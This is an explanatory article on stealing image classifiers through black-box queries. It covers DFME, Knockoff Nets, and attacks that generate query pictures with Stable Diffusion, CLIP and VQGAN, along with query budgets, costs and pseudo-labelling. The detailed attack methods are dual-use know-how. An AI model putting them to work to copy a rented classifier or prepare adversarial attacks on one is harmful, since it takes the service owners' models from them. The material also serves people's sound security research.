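# Using vision-language models to generate queries for copying image classifiers

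## How a classifier is copied through its answers, and what CLIP adds

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes, such as bird species or types of land use. Many companies rent out classifiers as an online service. A customer sends an image and the service returns a prediction, while the model stays on the company's servers. But anyone who sends enough images and keeps the predictions can train a second model on them. Researchers call this model stealing, or model extraction. The classifier under attack is the victim model, and the copy is the attacker model, also called a surrogate, substitute, clone or knockoff. An attacker may want to earn money from the copy or use it to prepare further attacks on the original (Truong, Walls and colleagues, 2020, *Data-Free Model Extraction*).

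An attacker needs pictures to send to the classifier, but the classifier's training pictures are normally secret. Since 2023, several attacks have used text-to-image models, such as Stable Diffusion, to generate pictures from written prompts. The attacker can choose or adjust those prompts with CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture and text match.

### What the attacker can see

The attacker has black-box access, which means they can send images to the victim and see its answers, but cannot see its weights, architecture or training data. Each query costs money, so attacks work under a query budget, the number of images the attacker may send. Some papers give this budget as a total and others give it per class. For a victim with ten classes, 500 queries per class make 5,000 in total, and 2 million per class make 20 million. *Knockoff Nets* (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2018) gives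 the price of commercial image recognition as one to two dollars per thousand queries. At that rate, 5,000 queries cost 5 to 10 dollars, and 20 million cost 20,000 to 40,000 dollars.

Services also differ in how much they return. A soft label gives a probability for every class, for instance 0.70 for dog, 0.25 for cat and 0.05 for horse. A hard label gives only the top class, dog. The soft label is more useful to the attacker because it shows roughly where the picture lies between the classes. Orekondy and colleagues found that, on a victim with 256 object classes, copies trained on the top class alone reached 0.76 to 0.84 of the accuracy of copies trained on full probabilities. Copies trained on the two highest probabilities reached 0.91, and those trained on the five highest reached 0.96. Rounding every probability to two decimals barely reduced accuracy (0.99).

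Authors make different assumptions about what else the attacker knows. In *Knockoff Nets*, the attacker does not know what the classes stand for. In *Stealix* (Zhuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a method that learns its prompts from the victim's answers, the attacker sees only hard labels, has one real image per class, and does not know the class names. Other attacks that generate pictures from text start from the class names, which helps considerably if the names describe the pictures well.

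### Training the copy

Write $V_k(x)$ for the probability that the victim gives to class $k$ on image $x$, and $A_k(x)$ for the attacker model's probability. The attacker sends a set $Q$ of images and then adjusts the attacker model's parameters $\theta$ to minimise the average cross-entropy between the two:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{x\in Q}\Big(-\sum_{k=1}^{K}V_k(x)\,\log A_k(x;\theta)\Big)$$

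The inner sum is smallest when the attacker model gives each of the $K$ classes the same probability as the victim does. With a hard label, $V_k$ is 1 for the top class and 0 for the rest, so only the top class's term remains. If the attacker model currently gives dog a probability of 0.5 for the picture above, the hard label pushes that value towards 1, while the soft label pushes it towards 0.70. The formula doesn't use true labels, so if the victim classifies a wolf as a dog, the attacker model is trained to do the same.

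The formula averages over the images the attacker sent. But the attacker wants a low error on the kind of images the victim was built for, which the attacker doesn't have.

The copy can be scored on accuracy or agreement. Accuracy is the share of test images whose true labels the copy predicts. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, is the share on which the copy and the victim give the same answer, right or wrong. If both models are 90% accurate but err on different images, they agree on only 80%. When Orekondy and colleagues queried a 78.8% accurate victim with its own training images, the copy reached 82.6% accuracy, so the two models must have disagreed on at least 3.8% of the test set. The extra accuracy is useful to someone who wants a free classifier, but the disagreement is a problem for someone who wants to find the victim's mistakes by studying the copy.

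Even so, most published results are accuracies. Truong and colleagues define the attacker's goal as agreement with the victim on the kind of images it classifies, but report accuracy. *CaBaGe* (2024), another generator-based attack, reports accuracy in its main results and fidelity in a supplement.

### Sending unrelated photographs

Truong and colleagues tested how much the choice of images matters. Their victim classified CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 95.5% accuracy. They queried it with images from other public collections and trained a copy on each set of answers. The copy trained with CIFAR-100, whose photographs come from the same larger source as CIFAR-10's, reached 93.5% accuracy. Training with house numbers from SVHN gave 66.6% at best, and training with handwritten digits from MNIST gave 37.2%. The victim will assign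 a handwritten seven to one of its ten classes, but that answer reveals little about how it separates cats from dogs.

How much the choice of query images matters depends on the task. When the victim classified digits in house numbers, querying it with random noise was enough to produce a copy with over 84% accuracy. Truong and colleagues attributed this to the simplicity of digit recognition. They concluded that for harder tasks, the similarity of the query images to the victim's own images appears critical.

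*Knockoff Nets* is the best-known attempt to copy classifiers using whatever photographs are at hand. Orekondy and colleagues built four victim classifiers, one each for 256 kinds of object, 200 bird species, 67 indoor scenes and five grades of diabetic eye disease. Their attacker drew random photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million images in a thousand categories, recorded the victim's probabilities, and used them to train a copy that started from ImageNet-trained weights. They repeated the attack with OpenImages, another public collection. After 60,000 queries, the copies had 81% to 96% of their victims' accuracy. Most surprisingly, the copy of the bird classifier scored 68.0% against the victim's 76.5%, even though only 1% of the bird species appear among the ImageNet categories.

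They also tried a version that learns which categories of photograph to draw from. It is rewarded when the victim is confident, when the answers cover many classes, or when the copy's prediction is far from the victim's. This helped a lot when the pool contained the victim's own training images. The bird copy then needed 10,000 queries to match what random drawing achieved with 60,000. With unrelated pools the gain was mostly small, and on eye disease with ImageNet pictures the result fell from 47.7% to 44.6%.

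These results rely on favourable conditions: soft labels, a very large and varied pool, and a pre-trained copy. A survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), reports later tests in which the attack did well provided that victim and copy both started from pre-trained networks. Zhuang and colleagues removed most of these advantages. They queried a CIFAR-10 victim with satellite photographs, allowed only hard labels and stopped at 5,000 queries. The copy reached 24.4% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Their test changes pool, budget and label type together, so it does not show which of them lowered the accuracy. The method is still used as a standard attack, for instance in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026).

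### Training a generator from scratch

If no suitable photographs exist, the attacker can try to manufacture images. Truong and colleagues proposed the method that later work usually takes as its reference point, DFME (data-free model extraction). It needs no real images at all. A generator, which is a small neural network, turns random numbers into an image. The attacker sends the image to the victim, runs it through the attacker model as well, and measures how far apart the two answers are. Training then alternates. The attacker model changes so as to reduce the disagreement, and the generator changes so as to produce images that increase it:

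$$\min_{A}\ \max_{G}\ \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,L\big(V(G(z)),\,A(G(z))\big)\big]$$

Here $z$ is the random input and $G(z)$ is the image. $L$ adds up the absolute differences between the two models' logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities. A service returns only probabilities, but the attacker can recover the logits closely enough by taking logarithms and subtracting their mean. With KL divergence as $L$, the more common measure of distance between two sets of probabilities, the CIFAR-10 copy reached 76.7% accuracy instead of 88.1%, apparently because the training signal fades as the copy gets close to the victim.

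The generator's half of the game has a difficulty. To learn which change to an image would increase the disagreement, one would normally differentiate through both models, and the victim's insides are hidden. DFME estimates the slope by trial. It takes an image $x$, shifts it by a tiny amount $\epsilon=0.001$ in a random direction $u$, queries the victim on both versions and compares:

$$\hat g = d\;\frac{L(x+\epsilon u)-L(x)}{\epsilon}\;u$$

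where $d$ is the number of values in the image. One such direction per step gives a very rough estimate, but it is cheap, and it always points uphill rather than down. In the default setting about 71% of the queries train the copy and the remainder goes on slopes. After 20 million queries with soft labels, the copy of the 95.5% accurate CIFAR-10 victim reached 88.1%. That is 400 queries for every image in the CIFAR-10 training set.

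Zhuang and colleagues reran DFME under conditions closer to a real service, with 2 million queries per class. They first repeated the original setup, then stored the images in the standard format, and then also restricted the victim to hard labels.

| Victim's images | Victim accuracy | DFME, soft labels | with standard image format | with hard labels as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.8% | 87.4% | 76.4% | 23.7% |
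| DomainNet (ten classes of photographs, sketches and paintings) | 83.9% | 83.0% | 72.0% | 18.5% |
| EuroSAT (satellite photographs) | 98.2% | 19.0% | 10.2% | 11.1% |
| PASCAL VOC (everyday scenes, 256 by 256 pixels) | 82.7% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 6.6% |

The first drop on CIFAR-10, from 87.4% to 76.4%, comes from rounding. The generator produces pixel values anywhere between −1 and 1, but an ordinary image file has only 256 levels for each colour value, spaced about 0.008 apart on that scale. A shift of 0.001 is an eighth of that gap, so most pixels round to the same level with or without it, and the attacker compares two nearly identical images. Some signal probably survives, because when Truong and colleagues reversed the direction of the estimated slope at random half of the time, their copy never passed 20%, far below 76.4%.

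Hard labels remove most of what is left. A shift this small almost never moves an image across a class boundary, so the victim gives the same class twice and the comparison reveals nothing about it. Hard labels also hide the raw scores that the loss compares. On satellite photographs and the larger PASCAL images, DFME failed even without either restriction. Zhuang and colleagues suspect that image size caused the failure on PASCAL.

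Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2024) got much worse results from DFME with the same total of 20 million soft-label queries on CIFAR-10. Their paper, *Efficient and Effective Model Extraction*, proposes a rival method (E3) that picks real photographs by class name. Their DFME copy reached 40.6% against a ResNet-18 victim and 31.2% against a ResNet-34. Zhuang and colleagues also attacked a ResNet-34, and their result was 56 points higher, a gap that is hard to put down to chance. Truong and colleagues had warned that the outcome can be sensitive to training settings, and that their budgets leave out the queries spent on finding good settings. Their own reconstruction of MAZE, a competing attack, reached only 45.6%, less than its developers had reported. When a new attack beats DFME, a good part of the margin may therefore come from how well the new attack's developers got DFME to run.

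Later generator attacks need fewer queries, though often still millions. In the experiments of *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025), two of them have a budget of 10 million queries each on CIFAR-10, and DFME has 30 million. *CaBaGe* counts up to 2 million queries as a limited budget. IDEAL, an attack that avoids estimating slopes through the victim, needed only 250,000 queries in the tests of Zhu and colleagues, but its copy of the ResNet-34 victim reached only 62.3%.

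Much of this effort goes into training a generator from scratch to learn what photographs look like. A pre-trained text-to-image model can already generate pictures of cats and ships, so the attacker's problem becomes prompting it for the right images, which requires some way of relating text to images.

### How CLIP relates text to pictures

CLIP stands for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the internet together with the text that accompanied them. It consists of two neural networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Because the lengths match, any picture can be compared with any text in one shared embedding space. The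 measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two vectors and ignores their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 24/25, or 0.96.

At first the two encoders produce vectors that have nothing to do with each other. Training brings them into line. Take a batch of $N$ images with their $N$ captions and compute the cosine $c_{ij}$ between every image $i$ and every caption $j$. Of these $N^2$ values, $N$ belong to true pairs and the others to mismatches. The loss treats each image as a multiple-choice question with the $N$ captions as options, and each caption as a question with the $N$ images as options:

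$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s c_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s c_{ij}}}+\log\frac{e^{s c_{ii}}}{\sum_{j}e^{s c_{ji}}}\right]$$

To lower the loss, the encoders must raise the cosines of true pairs and lower those of mismatched pairs, hence the name "contrastive". The model learns the scale $s$ along with its other parameters, up to a limit of 100. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each image had 32,767 wrong captions. They first tried a model that wrote out the caption word by word, but it was slow to train. Picking the right caption from a list is an easier task, and it trained the encoders much faster.

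A model trained this way can classify pictures for which it has seen no labelled examples, which is called zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each class, usually "a photo of a {class}", and computes its text vector. The user then computes the picture's vector, takes its cosine with each text vector, multiplies each cosine by $s$, and converts the results into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each number and divides it by the sum of the exponentials.

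Suppose a picture has cosines of 0.28 with "a photo of a dog", 0.25 with "a photo of a cat" and 0.20 with "a photo of a truck". With $s=100$, the scores are 28, 25 and 20, and the softmax gives about 95.2% for dog, 4.7% for cat and 0.03% for truck. Without the scale, the same cosines would give nearly equal probabilities of 35%, 34% and 32%. The scale therefore turns small differences in cosine into large differences in probability, and a cosine of 0.28 means little without the cosines for the other captions.

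CLIP needs to encode the sentences only once. Their vectors then serve as the fixed weights of a linear classifier. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) also presents the method this way. The best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, matching the original ResNet-50, which was trained on 1.28 million labelled images.

CLIP's accuracy depends on how the sentence is worded. On ImageNet, "A photo of a {label}." did 1.3 percentage points better than the bare class name. Radford and colleagues offer two explanations. Captions on the internet are seldom a single word, so a lone noun is an unusual input. Single words can also be ambiguous. ImageNet has one class for the crane that lifts loads and another for the bird, and a boxer may be a dog or an athlete. Averaging the vectors of 80 templates added another 3.5 points. For satellite images, the researchers used variants of "a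 satellite photo of a {label}.", but CLIP stayed weak on satellite images, on tumours in lymph node tissue and on German traffic signs. An attacker who uses CLIP inherits these strengths and weaknesses, since an ambiguous word like "crane" or the omission of "satellite" can spoil a request for a picture as easily as a classification.

### From a prompt to a picture

Stable Diffusion, the text-to-image model that Zhuang and colleagues use, makes a picture by removing noise. It starts from random values. At each step, a network estimates which part of the current values is noise, and the model removes a little of it. After a few dozen steps, a picture remains (Zhuang and colleagues use 25).

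The prompt enters through a text encoder. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces a vector for each. The denoising network receives these vectors at every step through cross-attention layers, in which each part of the emerging picture takes in information from the tokens most relevant to it. Most systems then exaggerate the effect of the prompt. They estimate the noise once with the prompt, $e_p$, and once with an empty prompt, $e_0$, and use

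$$e = e_0 + w\,(e_p - e_0)$$

with a guidance scale $w$ above 1. Zhuang and colleagues set it to 9. A high value keeps the pictures close to the prompt, generally at some cost in variety.

The experiments use Stable Diffusion 2, whose text encoder comes from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. The generator and the cosine similarity score therefore build on the same encoding of text, so a prompt chosen with the score will plausibly work in the generator. This is not guaranteed, because the generator uses the vectors of all the tokens, while the score uses a single summary vector for the whole text. A prompt can therefore score well against a picture and still generate something else.

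The same prompt with new random noise produces a different picture, so one prompt can fill an entire query budget. Generating pictures on the attacker's own computer takes computing time, but only sending them to the victim uses queries. An attacker can therefore generate far more pictures than the budget allows and use CLIP to choose which to send. The attacker computes the cosine similarity between each picture and the sentence for its intended class, then discards the pictures with low scores. However, the score doesn't measure how closely a picture resembles the victim's training data. A picture with a high score for "forest" may show a forest from the ground, when the victim was trained only on satellite images.

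The attacker can also use CLIP to find a prompt from a picture of the class, by searching for a prompt whose text vector is close to the picture's vector. The search minimises $1-\cos$ between the two vectors. It produces a hard prompt if it is restricted to tokens from the vocabulary, and a soft prompt if it can use any vectors. A hard prompt is readable as text but is often gibberish. Both kinds of search need an example picture but not the class name, and *Stealix* builds on this approach.

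CLIP's text encoder is useful even without images, because the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two class names indicates how related the classes are. Zhu and colleagues use the text encoder of MobileCLIP, a lightweight relative of CLIP, to compare the victim's class names with the thousand ImageNet category names, and then draw more of their queries from the closest categories. Their queries are real photographs, and the attack uses no image generator.

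## The case for fixed prompts built from class names

The simplest way to get query images from a text-to-image model is to put each class name into a fixed sentence, such as "a photo of a {class}", and generate as many images as the attack needs. The wording does not change in response to the victim model's outputs.

Fixed prompts need only the class names, which a company that rents out a classifier normally publishes, since customers could do little with a prediction of "class 7". Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks*, give this as their reason for assuming that the attacker knows what the classes mean. They also argue that text-to-image models learn from so many pictures that these very probably include the kind the victim learned from. The attacker can then skip the most demanding part of an attack like DFME, which is training a new generator for every victim.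 Since each generated picture comes with a class name, the attacker can also train a copy before querying the victim.

In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the accuracy of such a copy on CIFAR-10. It reached 80.6% without any queries to the victim, compared with 93.9% for the victim itself. DFME needed 20 million queries to reach 88.1%.

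### Using the victim to sort the pictures

In July 2023, Shao, Meng and colleagues described one of the first attacks of this kind in *Latent Code Augmentation Based on Stable Diffusion for Data-free Substitute Attacks*. They prompted Stable Diffusion with class names and tested the images on a CIFAR-100 victim classifier. For some classes, the classifier recognised fewer than 10% of the images. Besides ordinary photographs, Stable Diffusion had produced drawings, landscapes, close-ups and pictures of text.

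Their remedy first tests each picture by querying the victim with the original and a slightly noisy copy. They keep the picture if the two answers are the same or nearly so. The idea comes from membership inference, which tries to find out whether a picture was in a model's training set and relies on models giving more stable answers on pictures they trained on. The generator had just made these pictures, so none of them was in the training set. In practice the test selects pictures well inside one of the victim's classes. Collecting ten pictures per class on CIFAR-10 took 389 queries, at two per picture tested, so about half of the pictures passed.

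The second step produces variations on the pictures that passed. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of a picture, its latent code. Shao and colleagues shift, crop or blur this code, or blend the codes of two pictures. Stable Diffusion then makes a new picture from the altered code and the class name. They send every new picture to the victim and train the copy on the answers.

The goal was to fool the victim with adversarial images, which are pictures with small changes that make a classifier err. The attacker works out the changes on the copy and hopes they also fool the victim. On CIFAR-100, this succeeded 60.9% of the time when the copy had trained on plain class-name pictures, 65.5% when it had trained only on the stable ones, and 97.6% with the variations. The variations therefore helped far more than the stability test. Hard labels gave almost the same results.

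The attack uses many queries, with a total budget of 500,000 on CIFAR-10 and 1 million on CIFAR-100. Nearly all of the 500,000 go on training. The stability test, which Shi and colleagues blame for the high total, uses fewer than 400. More seriously, Shao and colleagues report only how often they fooled the victim, which is a poor guide to the quality of the copy. When Shi and colleagues tracked this success rate and the copy's accuracy during training, the success rate peaked within the first five passes through the data and then fell, while accuracy kept rising.

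Ye and colleagues also use the victim to select pictures. For CIFAR-10, they generate 250 pictures per class with SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, and discard any that the victim does not assign to the intended class. They then add increasing amounts of random noise to an accepted picture, querying the victim with a batch of noisy versions at each step. They keep the batches until one contains a picture that the victim misclassifies, so the collection extends towards the edge of the class. Finally, they remove pictures for which the victim's probabilities are statistical outliers.

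Ye and colleagues' copy of an 88.7% accurate CIFAR-10 victim reached 82.6% accuracy and 83.7% agreement with the victim. For comparison, they trained a copy with the victim's architecture on the victim's training set, and it reached 85.3% accuracy and 89.4% agreement. The copy trained on generated pictures was therefore 2.7 points lower in accuracy but 5.7 points lower in agreement. The larger gap in agreement may come from the sorting, which keeps only pictures on which the victim's answer matches the prompt, so the copy never trains on an example of the victim's mistakes. Ye and colleagues reply that the victim's biases still shape the data, because the pictures it gets wrong are missing. But those biases are presumably harder to learn from missing pictures than from the victim's explicit wrong answers.

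On a skin cancer classifier with two classes, the copy reached 90.1% accuracy against the victim's 92.3%. This result is less impressive given that a copy trained on random noise and the victim's answers reached 82.3%, compared with only 38.3% on CIFAR-10.

The generator may also have seen public collections such as CIFAR-10 during its own training. To check whether this mattered, Ye and colleagues built a new test set from videos of cats, dogs and birds, including some they filmed themselves. The copy reached 86.1% accuracy and 88.3% agreement on this set, so the attack does not depend on memorised test pictures. However, cats, dogs and birds are among the easiest things to ask a generator for.

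### Generating more pictures than the victim sees

An attacker can send the victim far more or far fewer pictures than it generates. Ye and colleagues generated 250 pictures per class for CIFAR-10 and added 6,000 noisy versions per class. The victim had to classify all of them, which makes at least 6,250 queries per class, or 62,500 in total. CIFAR-10's training set has only 50,000 pictures. In a separate test without the noisy versions, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 67.2%.

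Shi and colleagues instead generated many pictures and queried the classifier with few of them. Hondru and Ionescu (2023) did the same in *Towards Few-Call Model Stealing via Active Self-Paced Knowledge Distillation*. The table shows one CIFAR-10 setting for each attack.

| Attack | Prompt | Generator | Generated per class | Queried per class | Labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shao and colleagues | class name | Stable Diffusion 1 | about 50,000 | 50,000 | soft | 93.3% of adversarial images fool the victim |
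| Ye and colleagues | "Generate a single {class}, in a realistic style, with a clear background" | SDXL | 250 | at least 6,250 | soft | 82.6% accuracy |
| Shi and colleagues | "a photo of a {class}" | Stable Diffusion | 20,000 | 500 | hard | 81.5% accuracy |
| Hondru and Ionescu | "An image of a {class}" or "A photo of a {class}" | GLIDE | 5,000 | 512 | soft | 53.5% agreement |

The last result comes from a much weaker pair of networks, an AlexNet victim and a copy half its size, so it can't be used to rank the methods.

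Shi and colleagues generated 200,000 pictures and shrank them from 512 by 512 pixels to 32 by 32. They first trained the copy on all of them, using the class names as labels. Then they picked 5,000 pictures, spread evenly over the classes, queried the victim once with each, and continued training on its hard labels. These queries raised accuracy only from 80.6% to 81.5%, though the paper's text also gives other figures for this test, up to 87%. With 10,000 queries the copy reached 84.2%, and with 200,000 it reached 87.9%. When they skipped the first stage and used only the 5,000 answers, accuracy was 47.9%.

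With just 30 queries on ImageSquawk, a small subset of ImageNet, the copy reached 73.6% accuracy against the victim's 92.5%. Nearly all of the copy's accuracy must come from the class names. With soft labels, the copy reached 83.6%. The extra detail in 30 answers can hardly add ten points by itself, so something else in the training probably differed.

Tasks with more classes need far larger query budgets. On CIFAR-100, the copy reached 60.5% accuracy after 150,000 queries, compared with the victim's 79.9%. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it reached 46.0% after 200,000 queries, one for each generated picture, compared with the victim's 64.6%.

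Shi and colleagues compare the accuracy of their copies only with that of attacks that train a generator from scratch. With 5,000 queries to the same CIFAR-10 victim, none of these attacks produced a copy with more than 14% accuracy, because their generators were still producing noise. Even with 500,000 queries, they remained at least 20 points behind Shi and colleagues' method. The comparison strongly supports using a pre-trained generator, but it does not test whether a fixed prompt is the best way to use one.

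Generating pictures also takes time. Ye and colleagues needed about 10 hours for 2,500 pictures. At that speed, 200,000 pictures would take about 800 hours, or more than a month. An attacker could shorten this by dividing the work among several machines.

### Guessing the victim's answers for the other pictures

Shi and colleagues label the unqueried pictures with their class names. Hondru and Ionescu's method, ASPKD (active self-paced knowledge distillation), instead labels them with estimates of the victim model's outputs, called pseudo-labels.

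Suppose an attacker generates 5,000 pictures for each of ten classes and sends 500 per class to the victim. That makes 50,000 pictures but only 5,000 queries, so at the prices given in *Knockoff Nets* the attacker pays at most 10 dollars instead of 100. Both sums are small, but Hondru and Ionescu point out that many queries might also lead the provider to detect the attack.

ASPKD splits the query budget into three rounds, here of about 167 queries per class. At the start of each round, it runs the unqueried pictures through the current copy and records their feature vectors, the numbers that the network computes shortly before its final decision. It averages these vectors for each class and favours pictures whose vectors are close to an average. Hondru and Ionescu want to avoid outliers because the victim is more likely to mislabel them. This gives cleaner training data, but an attacker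 who wants the copy to agree closely with the victim can use the victim's mistakes.

After the copy has trained on the victim's answers, each remaining picture $x$ receives its pseudo-label. ASPKD finds the five answered pictures $x_1,\dots,x_5$ whose feature vectors are closest to that of $x$. With soft labels, it takes a weighted average of the victim's answers for them:

$$\hat V(x)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{5}(1-d_j)\,V(x_j)}{\sum_{j=1}^{5}(1-d_j)}$$

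Here $d_j$ is the cosine distance, which is one minus the cosine similarity. Take a picture generated from a cat prompt, with neighbours at distances of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3. If the victim gave these neighbours cat probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.2, the pseudo-label gives cat a probability of 0.65. With hard labels, the five neighbours vote. In both cases ASPKD discards the picture if the winning class differs from the class in its prompt, which removes around 2% of the pictures. The copy then trains on the answered and pseudo-labelled pictures together. By the end it has trained on almost ten times as many pictures as the victim has seen. (ASPKD also sets aside 15% of the pictures for validation, which this example ignores.)

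Errors can spread in two ways. First, each of the 45,000 unqueried pictures has five neighbours among the 5,000 answered ones, so an answer contributes to 45 pseudo-labels on average, and one unusual answer can affect dozens of pictures. Second, the neighbours depend on the copy's own features. If the copy cannot yet tell cats from small dogs, it will mix up their answers and then train on the result. ASPKD recomputes the pseudo-labels in each round, which may correct such errors as the copy improves.

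The rule for discarding pictures removes some errors but adds a bias. Suppose the victim assigns 90% of the pictures to the intended class, a share known as prompt consistency. Of the 4,500 unqueried pictures in a class, the victim would then put 450 in other classes. Discarding 2% removes 90 pictures, so even if all 90 are among those 450, at least 360 stay in the training set with the wrong top class. They outnumber the roughly 50 of the 500 answered pictures that show the copy where the victim departs from the prompt. With hard labels, every pseudo-label that survives is the class name from the prompt. Soft labels can preserve some of the victim's uncertainty, as in the cat example.

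In the experiments, pseudo-labels helped most when queries were very scarce. Hondru and Ionescu tested the AlexNet pair on CIFAR-10 with soft labels. At 8 queries per class, plain training gave 29.4% agreement and ASPKD gave 43.7%, about what plain training achieved with 64 queries per class. At 512 queries, close to the worked example, plain training gave 52.5% and ASPKD gave 53.5%. That one-point gain is smaller than the variation between runs, and about 150 extra queries per class would have produced a similar improvement. At 4,096 queries per class, ASPKD was still 1.5 points ahead, although almost no pictures remained to pseudo-label, so small gains like these may have little to do with the pseudo-labels.

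An attacker can also label unqueried pictures in other ways. In *Army of Thieves* (2024), the attacker trains five copies and accepts their confident predictions as labels.

Generated pictures were also not always better than real ones. In Hondru and Ionescu's CIFAR-10 experiments with Stable Diffusion, ASPKD fell behind *Knockoff Nets*, which used CIFAR-100 photographs, between 32 and 1,024 queries per class, but regained the lead at 2,048. But CIFAR-100 is an unusually good substitute for CIFAR-10, and ASPKD beat *Knockoff Nets* at every budget on food and on facial expressions.

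Hondru and Ionescu also trained a copy using class names alone, but it did much worse than Shi and colleagues' copy. A ResNet-18 trained on 4,096 GLIDE pictures per class reached 52.7% agreement with the victim. ASPKD passed that with only 64 queries per class. Shi and colleagues reached 80.6% accuracy with the same type of network, but they used a different generator, five times as many pictures and different training settings. How well an attacker can copy a classifier from class names without queries therefore depends heavily on how they generate the pictures and train on them.

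### How much the wording matters

The templates differ between attacks, but there is little sign that this matters for everyday objects. Ye and colleagues expanded their prompt for a cat with an automatic tool, which added a glossy coat, green eyes and a white background. The resulting CIFAR-10 copy was about as good as the one from the short prompt. Changing the image generator also made little difference. The copy's accuracy was 81.8% with Open-journey and 82.6% with SDXL. Hondru and Ionescu alternate between two templates for variety, but they note that most of it comes from the random noise each picture starts from.

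Hondru and Ionescu's generated pictures resembled the real ones least for facial expressions. The Fréchet Inception Distance between the two sets, which is lower for more similar collections, was 31 for food, 36 to 47 for CIFAR-10, and 174 for facial expressions. The attack still outperformed competing attacks on facial expressions, so the pictures were useful despite the poor resemblance.

Writing a one-line prompt template for a class name such as "truck" requires hardly any expertise. Zhuang and colleagues object that these attacks rely on handwritten prompts, which limits automation and is difficult for attackers with little expertise. Their objection is stronger when the class names are missing or misleading.

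In these four attacks, CLIP serves only as Stable Diffusion's text encoder. GLIDE can also use CLIP to guide the picture, but Hondru and Ionescu chose its other guidance method. None of the attacks measures how well a finished picture matches its class name. Shao et al. and Ye et al. instead query the victim with pictures that they then discard. CLIP could reject many of the drawings and pictures of text before they reach the victim.

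## Matching images to class text in the embedding space, and varying the text

An attacker can use CLIP to generate images as well as to reject them. The attacker starts with a random image and changes it step by step until its CLIP vector is close to the CLIP vector for a class prompt, such as "a photo of a dog".

### Adjusting a picture until it matches the text

Crowson, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *VQGAN-CLIP*, described the best-known version. They adjust a compressed form of the picture instead of its pixels. VQGAN is a network that compresses a picture into a small grid of vectors, the latent code $z$, and its decoder $G$ turns such a code back into a picture. Write $x=G(z)$ for the picture, $u$ for CLIP's vector of the picture and $v$ for its vector of the prompt. The loss is the square of the angle $\theta$ between the two vectors:

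$$L(z)=\theta^2,\qquad \theta=\arccos\big(\cos(u,v)\big)$$

A smaller angle means a higher cosine similarity, so lowering the loss makes the picture a better match for the prompt. The text vector $v$ stays fixed throughout. To find out how to change the latent code, the attacker applies the chain rule:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z}=\left(\frac{\partial x}{\partial z}\right)^{\!\top}\left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial u}$$

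The three factors, from right to left, describe how the loss depends on the picture's vector, how that vector depends on each pixel, and how each pixel depends on the latent code. The middle factor comes from CLIP's image encoder and the left one from VQGAN's decoder. An optimiser then shifts $z$ slightly to lower the loss and repeats the process, while the weights of both networks stay the same.

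CLIP's weights are public, so the attacker can compute this gradient exactly without querying the victim, whereas DFME uses queries to estimate gradients. Here the attacker queries the victim only to label the finished images.

Matching takes much more computing time than using a text-to-image model. Crowson and colleagues used 400 steps per picture, which took about 188 seconds on a V100 graphics card. GLIDE, the text-to-image model that Hondru and Ionescu used, took about 10 seconds on the same card. At those speeds, 5,000 pictures would take 11 days by matching and 13 hours with GLIDE. Matching doesn't save queries, because neither method needs to query the classifier to make its pictures.

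Crowson and colleagues found that the gradient from a single picture is noisy, so they randomly crop, flip, tilt and recolour the picture many times and average the loss over the altered copies. An accidental pattern of pixels is less likely than a recognisable dog to still match the text after these changes. They also penalise large values in the latent code, which reduces patches of unwanted texture. *What do we learn from inverting CLIP models?* (2024) uses similar random alterations and penalties.

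Using a decoder to generate the images greatly improves accuracy. In *Open-Vocabulary Customization from CLIP via Data-Free Knowledge Distillation*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small classifiers on matched images for two sets of 100 ImageNet classes. Accuracy was 62.5% and 65.0% when they used VQGAN, but about 34% on both sets when they adjusted the pixels directly for 400 steps. Their VQGAN was trained on ImageNet photographs, which helped a little. With a version trained on OpenImages, accuracy was 59.4% and 63.7%.

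People still use the technique for art and design, for instance in *Generating Physically Sound Designs from Text and a Set of Physical Constraints* (2026). Its weaknesses as a source of training pictures are that the pictures tend to look alike and often don't look like photographs.

### Why the pictures come out alike or unnatural

Matching tends to produce similar pictures for the same text, because every random start is optimized toward the same text vector and nothing in the loss rewards a picture for differing from the previous one. A text-to-image model instead draws samples, so new random noise gives a different picture of a dog. *Distilling Vision-Language Foundation Models* (Chen, Xuan and colleagues, 2024) shows this lack of variety in VQGAN-CLIP pictures of people, elephants and houses, and describes it as collapse. An attacker who sends 500 near-copies to the victim pays for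 500 answers but learns little more than from one.

An image can also match its text well without looking realistic. When Crowson and colleagues asked people to rate how well images fitted their prompts, VQGAN-CLIP scored 4.6 out of 5 and the best version of GLIDE scored 3.3. But the raters were judging the fit to the prompt, and photorealism was not the goal. Wei and colleagues found that matched images of water lilies, tacos and chairs drifted towards artistic styles, which they attribute to CLIP's training on internet pictures of every kind.

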